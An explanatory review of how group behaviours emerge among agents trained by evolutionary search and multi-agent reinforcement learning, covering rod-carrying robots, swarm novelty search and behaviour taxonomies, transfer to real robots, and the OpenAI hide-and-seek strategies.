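# Understanding group behaviours that AI agents discover through evolution and reinforcement learning

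## What has to be explained when agents learn to act as a group

Multi-agent learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which several agents learn to act in a shared environment. The agents may be robots, characters in a game or programs that run on a language model. Their designers supply a way of scoring results, and a search procedure adjusts the agents until the scores are high. The procedure is usually either evolutionary search, which breeds better candidates from a population, or reinforcement learning, which improves agents by trial and error. Groups that learn in either way often divide roles, flock, queue or get in each other's way, although nobody programmed them to. This behaviour is hard to explain, partly because each agent's decisions come from a neural network, which is a mass of unlabelled numbers, and partly because it belongs to the group and not to any single network.

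### Two robots and a doorway

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-robot Cooperative Object Transportation using Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a conveniently small case. Two wheeled robots in a simulated room ten units square hold the ends of a rigid rod and must carry it out through a doorway two units wide. The rod is also two units long, so it doesn't fit through sideways with a robot at each end. The task was inspired by two people moving a large piece of furniture out of a room, and a long box would work as well as a rod.

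Each robot is an agent, which means it takes in information and acts on it. Its observation is the information it takes in at one moment, here eighteen numbers for the positions, orientations and velocities of the robot itself, its partner and the rod. Its action is one of four moves (forward left, forward right, backward left, backward right). After every step, each robot receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The reward is 400 once the whole rod is outside, −100 if either robot hits a wall, and −0.1 for any other step. An episode is one attempt of at most 1,000 steps, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in an episode. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to turn an observation into an action. The agents' policies together make up the joint policy.

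These two robots observe everything that matters, which is unusual. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy more generally as a mapping from an agent's whole history of observations and actions, because an agent with a partial view typically does better if it remembers. This makes the number of possible joint policies enormous. Suppose each robot had four actions but only two possible observations, and an episode lasted three steps. There would be 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories, hence 4⁷ = 16,384 policies for one robot and about 268 million for the pair. That is too many to inspect one by one, and real tasks are far larger. In recent work on carrying, *DeReCo* (2026) describes robots that first learn to grasp and lift together with complete information about the object, then retrain to manage with what each one observes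 locally.

### What each kind of training changes

Reinforcement learning changes the numbers (weights) inside the policy network. It doesn't change the sensors, the available actions, the reward or, usually, the layout of the network. In the rod experiment, the network estimates how much reward will follow each of the four moves over the rest of the episode. The robot takes the move with the highest estimate, except when it moves at random to explore. Training compares earlier estimates with the reward received plus the estimate for the next situation, and adjusts the weights to narrow the gap. In one version, both robots ran the same network and pooled their experience; in another, each had its own. After 30,000 episodes, the shared network got the rod out in 96.6% of 1,000 trials and the separate networks in 95.5%. An untrained controller succeeded in about 0.1%.

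Evolutionary search would approach the same task with a population of candidate policies, say a hundred sets of weights. Each candidate drives the robots for a few episodes and gets a total score. Copies of the high scorers, altered by small random changes or by mixing parts of two candidates, then replace the low scorers. In the basic form, a candidate does not learn during its own trial, and selection does not depend on which step earned the points. The sensors, actions and scoring rule again stay fixed, though some versions also let the layout of the network vary.

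### Which behaviour counts as emergent

Emergent behaviour here means a pattern in the group's conduct that neither the reward nor the program specifies. The order in which the robots leave is an example. Neither the reward nor the program assigns a leader, but Zhang and colleagues observed that the robot nearer the exit at the start usually went first, and that from equal starting positions robot 1 led in most cases. Turning the rod end-on is a borderline case, because the reward doesn't specify it but the rod can't fit through the exit any other way. Getting the rod outside is not emergent, because the reward specifies it.

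Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a formal version. Let $F$ be a yes-or-no test of conduct, $\pi_i$ the policy of agent $i$ and $\pi$ the joint policy. A property is emergent when

$$F(\pi) \neq F(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge F(\pi_N),$$

that is, when the verdict on the group differs from the verdict one gets by checking the agents one at a time. Their illustration also has a doorway. Two agents start in adjoining rooms, and each has to reach a target in the other room, at a cost of 1 per step and a gain of 50 on arrival. Each learns alone and learns correctly to take the shortest path. Put together at equal distances from the door, they arrive at the same moment and block each other until the episode runs out at step 30.

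The formula fits faults like this one well, but it needs a test that somebody has written down beforehand and can apply to a single agent. The rod-carriers have no such test, because nobody specified who should lead and one robot cannot lead alone. The looser wording is more useful for behaviour that is surprising without being wrong.

Sometimes the reward does not refer to other agents. In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) put simulated birds with camera vision in a plain white chamber. They rewarded the birds only for curiosity, meaning for reaching views that the birds' internal models predicted badly, with a small penalty for moving. The birds learned to gather in groups. Lee and colleagues had expected this because groupmates were the least predictable things in the chamber.

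Some authors also call a single agent's skill emergent if it appeared during multi-agent training. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes such skills, such as tool use, from capabilities and goals that exist only at the level of the collective. For example, it may be unreasonable to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but attributing that goal to the colony may predict its behaviour very well.

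### Description, mechanism and origin

In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, proposed asking four questions about any behaviour: what function it serves, how it evolved, what mechanism produces it and how it develops in the individual. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies these questions to AI systems. For agents that learned as a group, it is simpler to ask three: what the group does (description), how each agent's policy produces that behaviour (mechanism) and why training selected it and not another (origin). Origin covers most of what Tinbergen meant by function, evolution and development, since the reward and the training run are on record.

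The description of the rod-carriers' behaviour is fairly complete. From random starting positions the pair succeeds about 97 times in 100, the rod goes through end-on, and the nearer robot tends to lead. "Lead" should be defined by something measurable, such as which robot crosses the threshold first. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) cites the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental faculty where a lower one would explain the behaviour. Two robots that each pick the highest-valued move might look exactly as if one were deferring to the other, which is what the words "leader" and "follower" suggest.

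The mechanism is only partly known. When both robots run the same network, any difference in their behaviour has to come from a difference in what they observe. If one robot is nearer the door, distance is the obvious candidate. When they are equally near, they still differ in which side of the doorway they stand on and in the angle of the rod, which Zhang and colleagues happened to measure along a line pointing at robot 1. Either difference could be enough to make robot 1 go first. This is an untested guess, but it shows how an explanation of the mechanism should trace a robot's move from its input through its policy.

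Agreement between agents' predictions is easy to mistake for the mechanism behind their group behaviour, because two robots can make similar predictions about how an episode will end while neither responds to the other. Zhang and colleagues proposed measuring cooperation by how closely the two robots' reward estimates agree, and with the shared network the average gap fell from 11.72 early in training to 3.77 at the end. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) draws a distinction that applies here, between explaining an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions.

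The robots learned this behaviour through rewards. The large reward arrives only at the exit, so the networks have to learn its value there first and then at progressively earlier steps. After a million steps of experience, they still undervalued roughly the first 70% of a successful trajectory; after three million, their estimates resembled the final ones. The penalty for each step presumably favours sending the nearer robot first, since that wastes less time. Wandering for a whole episode incurs a penalty of 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, the same as a crash. If the crash penalty were only 1, hitting the wall immediately would score 99 points better than wandering. Zhang and colleagues chose the larger penalty because training could otherwise have settled on crashing immediately. None of this explains why robot 1 goes first in ties, where either order would seem to earn about the same. That may be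 an accident of one training run, and repeating the training from other random starts would help to test this.

Researchers have tended to neglect how agents' behaviour arises. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) notes that work on explainable reinforcement learning puts limited emphasis on analysing the training process objectively.

### What an explanation has to survive

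An explanation should predict what the agents do in situations not used to construct it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, show why fitting familiar cases is not enough. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets, using examples in which two rules always agreed: "equally many opening and closing brackets" and "properly nested". Every network reached at least 99% accuracy. On strings such as ")(", where the rules disagree, some networks counted brackets, some checked the nesting, and a few judged by the first bracket alone. Similarly, if the nearer robot had also stood on the left in every recording of the rod-carriers, "the nearer one leads" and "the left one leads" would fit equally well. Telling which was right would require a new trial in which the nearer robot started on the right.

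However, a wrong explanation can still predict behaviour correctly. Li and colleagues could forecast from certain internal patterns which networks would follow the nesting rule, but when they disabled the components responsible, they found that some had been working against it. A claim about what produces a behaviour must therefore also hold up under intervention, which means deliberately changing an input, an internal value or an agent and observing the effect on the behaviour. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) counts changes inside a network, such as setting a unit to zero or copying in a value from another run, as interventions. For the tie between the robots, one would add half a turn to the rod angle that both receive. If robot 2 then leads, the angle matters, but if nothing changes, the guess was wrong.

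*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out which claims each kind of evidence supports. A correlation between a network's activity and leading shows that the activity can be used to identify the leader. If changing the activity changes the leader, that shows the activity has an effect under the conditions tested. Saying that robot 2 would have led in one particular run is a stronger, counterfactual claim, and in language models such claims remain largely unverifiable. They are easier to test in simulated robots, because an experimenter who has saved the full state can often restart the same episode and change one thing.

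The last requirement is that a person can use the explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a full trace of a network's computation is always available and amounts to a proof that a given input produces a given output. For the rod network, which has two hidden layers of 256 units, such a trace would be accurate, but it would run through some 70,000 weights for every move, which is too long to help anyone understand the behaviour.

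*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes measuring how useful an explanation is by asking people to predict an agent's next action or state its goal. In an experiment in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants who read an explanation generated by the proposed method had odds of predicting the next action correctly that were 4 to 18 times as high as in three comparison conditions, one of which offered no explanation. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who read explanations by human experts. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that an insight should also enable concrete decisions outside interpretability research. For the robots, one such decision might be whether the pair can safely work at a wider door.

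### Explaining afterwards or training for readability

To explain the agents' behaviour, researchers can either train the agents as usual and explain the finished policies, or restrict the policies from the start so that people can see why the agents act as they do.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for explaining agents after training, which leaves their design unchanged. In their view, designing agents to be readable often reduces performance, scales badly to many agents and fails to capture emergent behaviour. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, provide an example of explaining agents after training. Their method summarises the order of tasks and the cooperation in trained policies, and answers questions such as why an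 agent did not do something. It significantly improved people's answers about the agents. Poupart and colleagues concede that explanations produced after training can be illusions that look plausible but predict poorly.

Grupen (2023) argues in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* that guesswork is especially unreliable for understanding groups. Joint behaviour can vary drastically with the random start of training, and reward curves alone do not show when it changes. A readable policy is built to show the factors behind each action. Grupen's version, the concept bottleneck policy, must estimate named facts before it acts. In his experiments it performed as well as ordinary policies, which counts against the claim that readable policies must perform worse.

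The harder problem is that somebody has to choose the facts in advance, and emergent behaviour is by definition unplanned. A designer of the rod-carriers would surely list the distance to the door, but probably not the direction of the rod's axis. A policy limited to that list would break ties in some other way, so the designer would understand a different behaviour from the one that unrestricted training found. Readable policies seem better when people know the relevant facts and will rely on the agents afterwards. An explanation of a behaviour that has already emerged must start from the policies that produced it.

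That work naturally begins with the search procedure, evolutionary or reinforcement learning, because the procedure determines what could have been selected and what evidence remains. The investigator then collects recordings of the training runs, along with copies of the agents saved during training, and sorts the recordings into distinct behaviours. Before looking for the mechanism of any coordination, the investigator has to test whether the agents depend on one another. If they do, the next steps are to trace the pattern to what each agent observes, interpret the agents' networks, and condense the findings into rules. People who took no part in the work can then try to use those rules, which is often when misunderstandings first come to light.

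## How evolutionary search finds group behaviours

Evolutionary search usually scores a robot swarm as a whole rather than scoring each robot. In the simplest experiments, every robot runs a copy of the same policy, usually called a "controller" in swarm robotics.

### One generation, step by step

In *Environment induced emergence of collective behaviour in evolving swarms with limited sensing* (2022), van Diggelen, Luo and colleagues evolved a controller for 14 simulated robots that had to move towards the centre of an arena, where a quantity such as light was strongest. Each robot could measure the light only where it stood. It could also sense the distance and heading of the nearest robot in each of four directions, giving it nine inputs in all. A small neural network converted these inputs into a turning rate and a forward speed. Most of the network's weights were random and fixed, so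 the search set only the last 18, which make up the genome.

The search began with 25 random genomes. The program copied each genome to all 14 robots, simulated the swarm for ten minutes and scored it by the average light level at the robots' positions. It ran every swarm twice and kept the lower score to reduce the effect of lucky runs. To make a new genome, it picked three at random and added half the difference between two of them to the third. For instance, if a weight is 2.0 in one genome and 3.0 and 1.0 in the other two, its new value is 2.0 + 0.5 × (3.0 − 1.0) = 3.0. Each new value then replaced the old one with a probability of 90%. The best 25 of the old and new genomes went on to the next generation, and the search stopped after 100 generations.

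This procedure is differential evolution, a close relative of the genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm usually has separate steps for recombination and mutation. Douglas, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Building Large-Scale Drone Defenses from Small-Team Strategies*, used one to evolve small teams of drones that defend a target. Their genome describes a whole team: for each drone it lists a ready-made tactic, a starting place and one parameter. The algorithm scored 1,024 random teams by their win rate over 128 simulated battles. It carried the top 20% forward and chose parents by tournament, which means drawing a few candidates at random and taking the best of them. In 70% of cases it cut two parents' genomes at one point and joined the front of one to the back of the other. Random changes to some entries then kept the population varied. (Evolution can also adjust the settings of reinforcement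 learning and leave the policies to learn for themselves, as in the training of agents for the game Capture the Flag.)

A swarm's genome fixes the network, the network fixes how each robot reacts, and the robots' reactions combine into the group's behaviour. Only that behaviour is scored. In the light-seeking task, the score would have been the same whether the robots moved towards the light together or separately. Van Diggelen and colleagues still saw the best swarms repeatedly line up and travel as a group, and the light level rose mostly while they were aligned. They argue that a lone robot without memory could not solve the task, because it cannot tell in which direction the light increases. That makes it likely, but not certain, that the robots were relying on each other. Robots that simply slowed down in bright places would also collect there without coordinating.

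### When a fixed goal traps the search

Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, gave five simulated robots a single charging station with room for one. Each robot started with 1,000 units of energy and used 5 units a second standing still or 10 at full speed. Each trial lasted 250 seconds. The score was 0.9 times the fraction of robots alive at the end, plus 0.1 times the robots' average energy as a fraction of the maximum.

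Robots that never recharge score higher if they move less. At full speed, they run out of energy after 100 seconds, so their average energy over the trial is 20% of the maximum and they score 0.02. If they stand still, they last 200 seconds, average 40% and score 0.04, but they will not find the station. Selection therefore favours slower and slower robots and moves away from the behaviour that would score 0.9 or more, a problem evolutionary researchers call deception.

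In 10 of 30 runs, the search never produced a swarm in which even one robot reliably survived. In the low-scoring runs, either the robots barely moved, or one robot occupied the station for the whole trial while the others ran out of energy. Another 10 runs came close to the maximum score, so the search could avoid these behaviours but often didn't. Smith, Hunjet and colleagues (2019) had similar trouble in *Swarm Behaviour Evolution via Rule Sharing and Novelty Search* when they evolved condition-and-action rules for swarms that relay data.

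Both groups turned to novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley had developed for deceptive problems. It ignores the goal and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. The experimenter first chooses a behaviour measure, a short list of numbers that summarises what the group did. An archive stores the lists for behaviours already seen. If $b$ is the list for a new behaviour and $a_1, \dots, a_p$ are the $p$ nearest lists in the archive, then

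$$\text{Novelty}(b) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \text{dist}(b, a_i),$$

where dist is usually ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose the two numbers are the fraction of robots that survive and their average energy, as in one of Gomes and colleagues' experiments. A new swarm gets (0.6, 0.5). The archive holds (0.6, 0.4), (0.6, 0.7), (0.2, 0.2) and (0.0, 0.1), and $p$ is 3. The distances to the three nearest points are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so the novelty is 0.8 / 3 ≈ 0.27. If this behaviour enters the archive and another swarm then does exactly the same, the three nearest distances are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the novelty is 0.10. This drop in novelty for repeated behaviours pushes the search towards new ones.

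With those two numbers as the measure, novelty search consistently found swarms in which four or five robots survived. The goal still partly guided the search, since both numbers are also part of the original score. On an easier task, gathering seven robots in one place, the ordinary goal was not deceptive, and the best versions of the two methods reached similar scores. But novelty search also found swarms that gathered by following the walls. The goal-driven search hardly explored these, because going to the walls first moves the robots further apart.

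Novelty alone doesn't make a behaviour useful, as *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) points out, and several later methods reward both novelty and quality. Pure novelty search still makes sense when someone has no task in mind and wants to know what a given kind of robot can do.

### Robots with one bit of information

The simplest swarm in this line of work uses a robot with two wheels and a forward-facing sensor that reports only whether another robot is in view. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, describe its controller with four numbers between −1 and 1: the left and right wheel speeds when the sensor sees nothing, and the left and right wheel speeds when it sees a robot. There is no memory and no calculation. In steps of 0.1, that allows 21⁴ = 194,481 controllers. These are some that they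 found, each running on 24 simulated robots:

| Group behaviour | Wheels, nothing in view | Wheels, robot in view | What the group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic pursuit | −0.7, 0.3 | 1.0, 1.0 | Forms an even, rotating ring |
| Milling | 0.6, 1.0 | 0.4, 0.5 | Circles a common centre without an even ring |
| Aggregation | −0.7, −1.0 | 1.0, −1.0 | Gathers in a clump |
| Dispersal | 0.2, 0.7 | −0.5, −0.1 | Spreads out |
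| Wall-following | 1.0, 0.9 | 1.0, 1.0 | Travels along the walls |

Dispersal is fairly easy to understand from the numbers, since a robot that sees another backs away. Cyclic pursuit is harder to understand. A robot that sees no other robot turns its wheels in opposite directions and rotates by 0.1 radian per step, or one full turn in about 63 steps. When it sees another robot, it drives straight ahead at two units per step. The 24 robots form a ring, even though none of the four numbers specifies a ring or any distance between robots.

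Recombination works directly on these lists. Joining the first half of the cyclic-pursuit controller to the second half of the dispersal controller gives [−0.7, 0.3, −0.5, −0.1], and the only practical way to find out what a swarm of such robots does is to simulate it. Usually the swarm does little of interest. Of 1,000 controllers that Mattson and Brown drew at random, they judged 777 uninteresting. They could discard some controllers before simulation because the robots would hardly move, spin in place, only shuttle back and forth, or do almost the same thing whether or not they saw another robot. This filter removed 230 of the 777, but it also removed 12 interesting controllers.

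### Sorting an archive into a taxonomy

After a few thousand evaluations, the archive holds too many behaviours for anyone to watch. The standard remedy, which Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced for these robots in 2018, is to group similar behaviours with the k-medoids algorithm. It divides the archive into a chosen number of clusters and returns the most central member of each. A person then watches and names only those examples, which produces a taxonomy of what the swarm can do.

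The results depend on how the search measures similarity between behaviours. Brown and colleagues used five hand-designed measures: the robots' average speed, their average distance from the group's centre, how much those distances vary, and two measures of how much the group circles its centre. In an even ring, for example, the distances hardly vary. With these measures they found the five behaviours in the table, plus a leftover class called "random". Milling was not previously known in such simple robots.

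Designing measures like these requires some idea of what the swarm will do. Mattson and Brown replaced them with a neural network that took a picture of the robots' final tracks as input and reduced it to five numbers. They first trained the network to place a picture closer to a cropped and rotated copy of itself than to a picture of another swarm. Then a person sorted some pictures into known or new classes, and further training moved pictures of the same class closer together. On 200 labelled examples, the final network placed a behaviour closer to one of its own class than to one of another class in 88.1% of comparisons, compared with 84.7% for the hand-made measures.

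The difference in discoveries was also small for one-sensor robots, with an average of 6.0 classes per search against 5.8. It was larger for robots with a second sensor, 6.1 against 5.1, presumably because the hand-made measures had been designed for the simpler robot. The two-sensor swarms also produced behaviours that were new to the researchers, including a ring of robots around a smaller ring and a circuit with inward dents. Random sampling found the dented circuit once in 160 tries, and Mattson and Brown's own method missed it. A taxonomy of this kind lists only what the search found, so it can easily miss rare behaviours.

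Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, did not use human labels. They trained a network on 6,000 short videos of swarms running random controllers, each reduced to three frames, using the same principle that altered copies of one video belong together. The learned measure helped most with dispersal. The hand-made measures failed to distinguish dispersal from random behaviour 27% of the time, and three searches using them found no examples of it, while searches using the learned measure found two on average.

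### Which discoveries worked on real robots

Until then, researchers had tested these taxonomies only in simulation. Mattson and colleagues used eight small robots, each costing about $80, in an arena 170 by 142 centimetres. Each search started with 50 random controllers and ran for 100 generations of 50, filling the archive, which they call a buffer, with 5,000 behaviours. The search computed each behaviour's novelty from its 15 nearest neighbours. Clustering then reduced the 5,000 behaviours to 10 examples.

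Before searching, the team corrected the simulator with measurements from the robots. The robots could drive at 20 centimetres a second, but at that speed they had too little time to notice each other, so the team limited them to 9 in the simulator. The original simulator let robots slide along walls and past each other without friction. The team made real robots collide and adjusted the simulated friction until the simulated collisions looked like the real ones. Some problems were easier to fix in the hardware. The original sensor missed half the robots at a distance of 25 centimetres, so they installed a better one, and they added a bumper to stop collisions from jamming the wheels.

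Six searches in the corrected simulator, three with the hand-made measures and three with the learned one, returned 60 controllers. Half of these showed a recognisable group behaviour, which was always aggregation, cyclic pursuit or dispersal. All three behaviours transferred to the real robots, where 20 of the 30 controllers worked at the first attempt and 27 within three attempts, without any adjustment. A controller counted as working if the group pattern appeared, even if individual robots did not follow their simulated paths.

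The team also ran three searches in the uncorrected simulator, using the learned measure. These returned 18 controllers with a group behaviour. Four worked at the first attempt, and five worked within three attempts. The behaviours included milling and wall-following, which the corrected simulator never produced and which never worked on the real robots. The real robots could not slide along the walls, and milling made them collide head-on and get stuck. The success rates are not strictly comparable, because only half of the 30 controllers came from the learned measure, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

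A behaviour discovered in simulation may be a product of the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) attributes the gap between simulated and real environments to differences in dynamics, sensing, control and system design. Novelty search probably makes the problem worse, because it rewards movements that no earlier candidate has made, and a flaw in the simulated physics can allow such movements. Anyone who wants to explain an evolved behaviour should first check that it persists when friction, sensor noise and speed are changed.

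Correcting the simulator does not fully solve the problem. Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors*, developed the correction process and used it to predict what a swarm would do at different speeds and turning rates. Only 5 of their 9 physical experiments matched the simulation. In a follow-up, *Analytical Swarm Chemistry*, Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2025) tested a single one-bit rule under different conditions. Depending on the number of robots, their speed and their field of view, the rule produced an ellipse, a colliding clump, several separate groups or a stable ring, called "milling" in this paper and cyclic pursuit in the other studies. Six real robots maintained the ring. With seven, the simulator still predicted a stable ring, but the real one gradually broke apart.

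Communication can be just as fragile. In *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) took the networks of two robots that had evolved to signal to each other while looking for food in a flat simulator and moved them, without retraining, to a three-dimensional simulator with friction and inertia. In 30 runs, one robot reached the food once and the other never did. Giving the second robot information about where the signal came from changed its path, but it still did not reach the food, so the problem may have been moving in the new physics rather than the signal.

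### Mixing two kinds of robot

In *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023) gave some robots in the swarm one controller and the rest another. Each candidate therefore had nine numbers, four for each controller and one for the proportion of robots that use the first. Across their experiments they found 23 behaviours, 18 of them new for robots this simple. Most combined two familiar behaviours, such as one type milling while the other disperses. A few were harder to predict, such as a line of robots chasing a robot of the other type, or one type trying to fence in the other as it spreads out.

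Their more troubling result was that novelty search could find fewer distinct behaviours than random sampling. They compared archives of 5,000 evolved candidates with archives of 5,000 random ones, sorting each into 20 clusters. With hand-made measures that treated the two types separately, evolution found 8.3 distinct behaviours, against 6.3 for the better of the random archives. With a general-purpose image network that had never been trained on swarms, evolution found only 4.7 and random sampling found 8.7. About 72% of the evolved examples were then uninteresting, compared with 27% of the random ones. The search probably favoured differences that changed the network's output but meant nothing to a human observer.

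They had more success when a person watched the three most novel behaviours of each generation and saved any that looked interesting. Over 50 generations, this yielded 16.7 behaviours on average, 91% more than the best automatic method. However, that person saw 150 candidates, while the clustering offered only 20. A fairer comparison is with a person who looked at 150 random candidates, which reduces the advantage to 39%. The person in these experiments was one of the researchers, who also decided what counted as a distinct behaviour, so other observers might get a different total.

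### What a behaviour measure cannot distinguish

Two behaviours that look quite different can produce the same measurements, which Gomes and colleagues call conflation. They showed its effect by changing the measure in the gathering task. When they recorded the robots' average distance from the group's centre, one loose group and several tight clumps could have the same value. The search found many behaviours that used the walls, where that distance changes most. When they recorded the number of clumps instead, the distances between clumps no longer affected the measure, and the search found a behaviour in which robots followed one another in single file.

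In the charging task, some swarms found an energy-saving solution in which a robot charges, moves a short distance away and waits there almost motionless until it needs energy again. This solution was less common with the two-number measure, which left out speed, than with a longer measure that included speed and distance from the station. But the longer measure made the search worse overall, because speed and distance are easy to vary without keeping any robot alive. In most of the behaviours explored with it, at most one robot survived.

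Averaging can also hide differences between behaviours. Gomes and colleagues averaged each measure over ten simulations, so a swarm that gathers tightly in five and scatters in the other five could get the same numbers as one that always half gathers. Learned measures can miss differences too. The video network in the real-robot study by Mattson and colleagues received three frames from the second half of each simulation, which contain little about how a pattern formed. Its training also treated mirror images as the same behaviour, so it did not teach the network to separate clockwise rings from anticlockwise ones. Mattson and Brown note that pictures would also leave out anything invisible, such as radio messages between robots.

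When two robots carried a rod through a doorway, one of them usually led. A natural measure based only on the rod's path would give the same numbers whichever robot went first, so no search or clustering that relied on it could have shown this.

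## How reinforcement learning finds group behaviours

Reinforcement learning learns from the rewards at individual steps, so it usually gets more information from each trial than evolutionary search does. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents this way at once, so each agent's policy changes while the others are still adapting to its old one.

### The training loop

Most of the experiments below use a second network, called the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and it serves only to help train the policy.

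Training repeats a short cycle. The agents play some episodes with their current policies, and the program records each agent's observations, actions and rewards. It then compares the reward that followed each action with the critic's estimate. Suppose the critic's estimate was 50 more points, and the agents collected 60 after one of them turned left. The program would adjust the policy's weights to make that turn more likely in similar situations. If they had collected only 40, it would make the turn less likely. The program also adjusts the critic to make its estimates more accurate, and the agents play again.

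When a team shares one reward, reinforcement learning can credit the wrong agent. If one agent turns left just as a teammate's move earns the team an extra 10 points, the first agent still becomes more likely to turn left. Such errors tend to cancel out over many episodes, though a useless habit that regularly accompanies a teammate's success could persist.

Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, divides MARL methods by how much the agents share. Under fully centralised control, one controller chooses everybody's actions. The number of combinations grows exponentially: with four moves each, two robots have 16 joint actions and ten robots have about a million. In fully decentralised training, each agent learns only from its own information. The most common arrangement is a compromise, in which training can use information that the agents will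 not have when they act. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it in symbols:

$$a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i) \quad \text{for each agent}, \qquad V(s) \quad \text{for the critic}.$$

Agent $i$ draws its action $a_i$ from its policy $\pi_i$ using only its own observation $o_i$, while the critic $V$ receives the full state $s$. The critic is used only during training. It can help an agent learn to respond to something the agent never observes directly, such as an opponent behind a wall. An explanation of that response must identify the cue in the agent's own observations or memory that the trained policy relies on.

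### Why the problem keeps changing

From one agent's point of view, the other agents are part of the environment. The chance that action $a_i$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ at training time $t$ is

$$P_i^t(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j^t(a_j \mid s),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents. The physics $P$ stays fixed, but the policies $\pi_j^t$ do not. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway and robot B waits 90% of the time. If robot A drives forward, it gets through nine times in ten. Then B learns to go first and waits only 20% of the time. A's move now works twice in ten, although neither the room nor A's policy has changed. If A learns to wait in response, B's problem changes as well.

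*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) maps where independent learning succeeds. Agents on a square grid learned to reach a single goal without a central critic. Each earned 1 point for arriving and lost 0.005 per step. The grids were 8 to 32 cells wide, and density ranged from one agent per 32 cells to one per two cells. Yamaguchi ran the training 50 times for each of 19 combinations of grid size and density, and measured how often every agent reached the goal. Yamaguchi also measured how much the errors in the agents' reward estimates varied, treating less variation as more stable.

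Coordination appeared on small, sparse grids. With 16 agents on a grid 16 cells wide, the agents learned to arrive close together and success rose smoothly. With 18 agents on a grid 24 cells wide, they repeatedly learned to arrive together and then lost the ability. With 144 agents on that grid, they jammed and did not recover.

Yamaguchi attributes the unstable region to the drift in $P_i^t$. The main evidence is a test in which the three regimes disappeared when agents no longer received their identification numbers as input. However, these "independent" learners all share one network and one store of experience. Without the numbers, the shared policy still changes during training, so by the formula each agent's problem still changes. Because the test removed differences between agents, its result suggests that identical networks need some such difference to coordinate.

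Training episodes end once the total reward reaches 80% of the number of agents, so a large group can run out of time before its last members arrive. If the test episodes ended the same way, part of the failure in large groups would come from how success was measured. Since any agent could reach this goal alone, success may also only mean that the agents stayed out of each other's way. The map is better evidence that size and crowding matter than that there are sharp boundaries between regimes.

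### Self-play

Self-play means training agents against copies or earlier versions of themselves. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that in simulated traffic, the other drivers improve along with the policy, so the exercises get harder without anyone designing them. Researchers call this an autocurriculum. When the two sides have different roles, each side has a new task when it has to respond to a new strategy from the other.

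The resulting arms race may not lead to steady progress. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a pursuing drone and an evading drone went through several cycles of adapting to each other during training. A rising reward for one side may only mean that the other has not yet adapted.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which was run at OpenAI. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with random walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. An agent could see other agents and objects only if they were in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front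 of it. It also had 30 range sensors around its body.

An episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move, and no agent received a reward for hiding or seeking. After that, the hiders received 1 point per step if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for going too far outside the play area. The reward had no term for boxes or ramps. Each agent ran the same policy network on its own observations, and the critic received the full state.

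Six strategies appeared:

| Strategy | Side | Approximate episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From early on |
| Building a shelter from boxes and walls, and locking the boxes | Hiders | 25 million |
| Using a ramp to jump into the shelter | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena before building | Hiders | 110 million |
| "Box surfing": climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding it to the shelter | Seekers | 380 million |
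| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | After box surfing |

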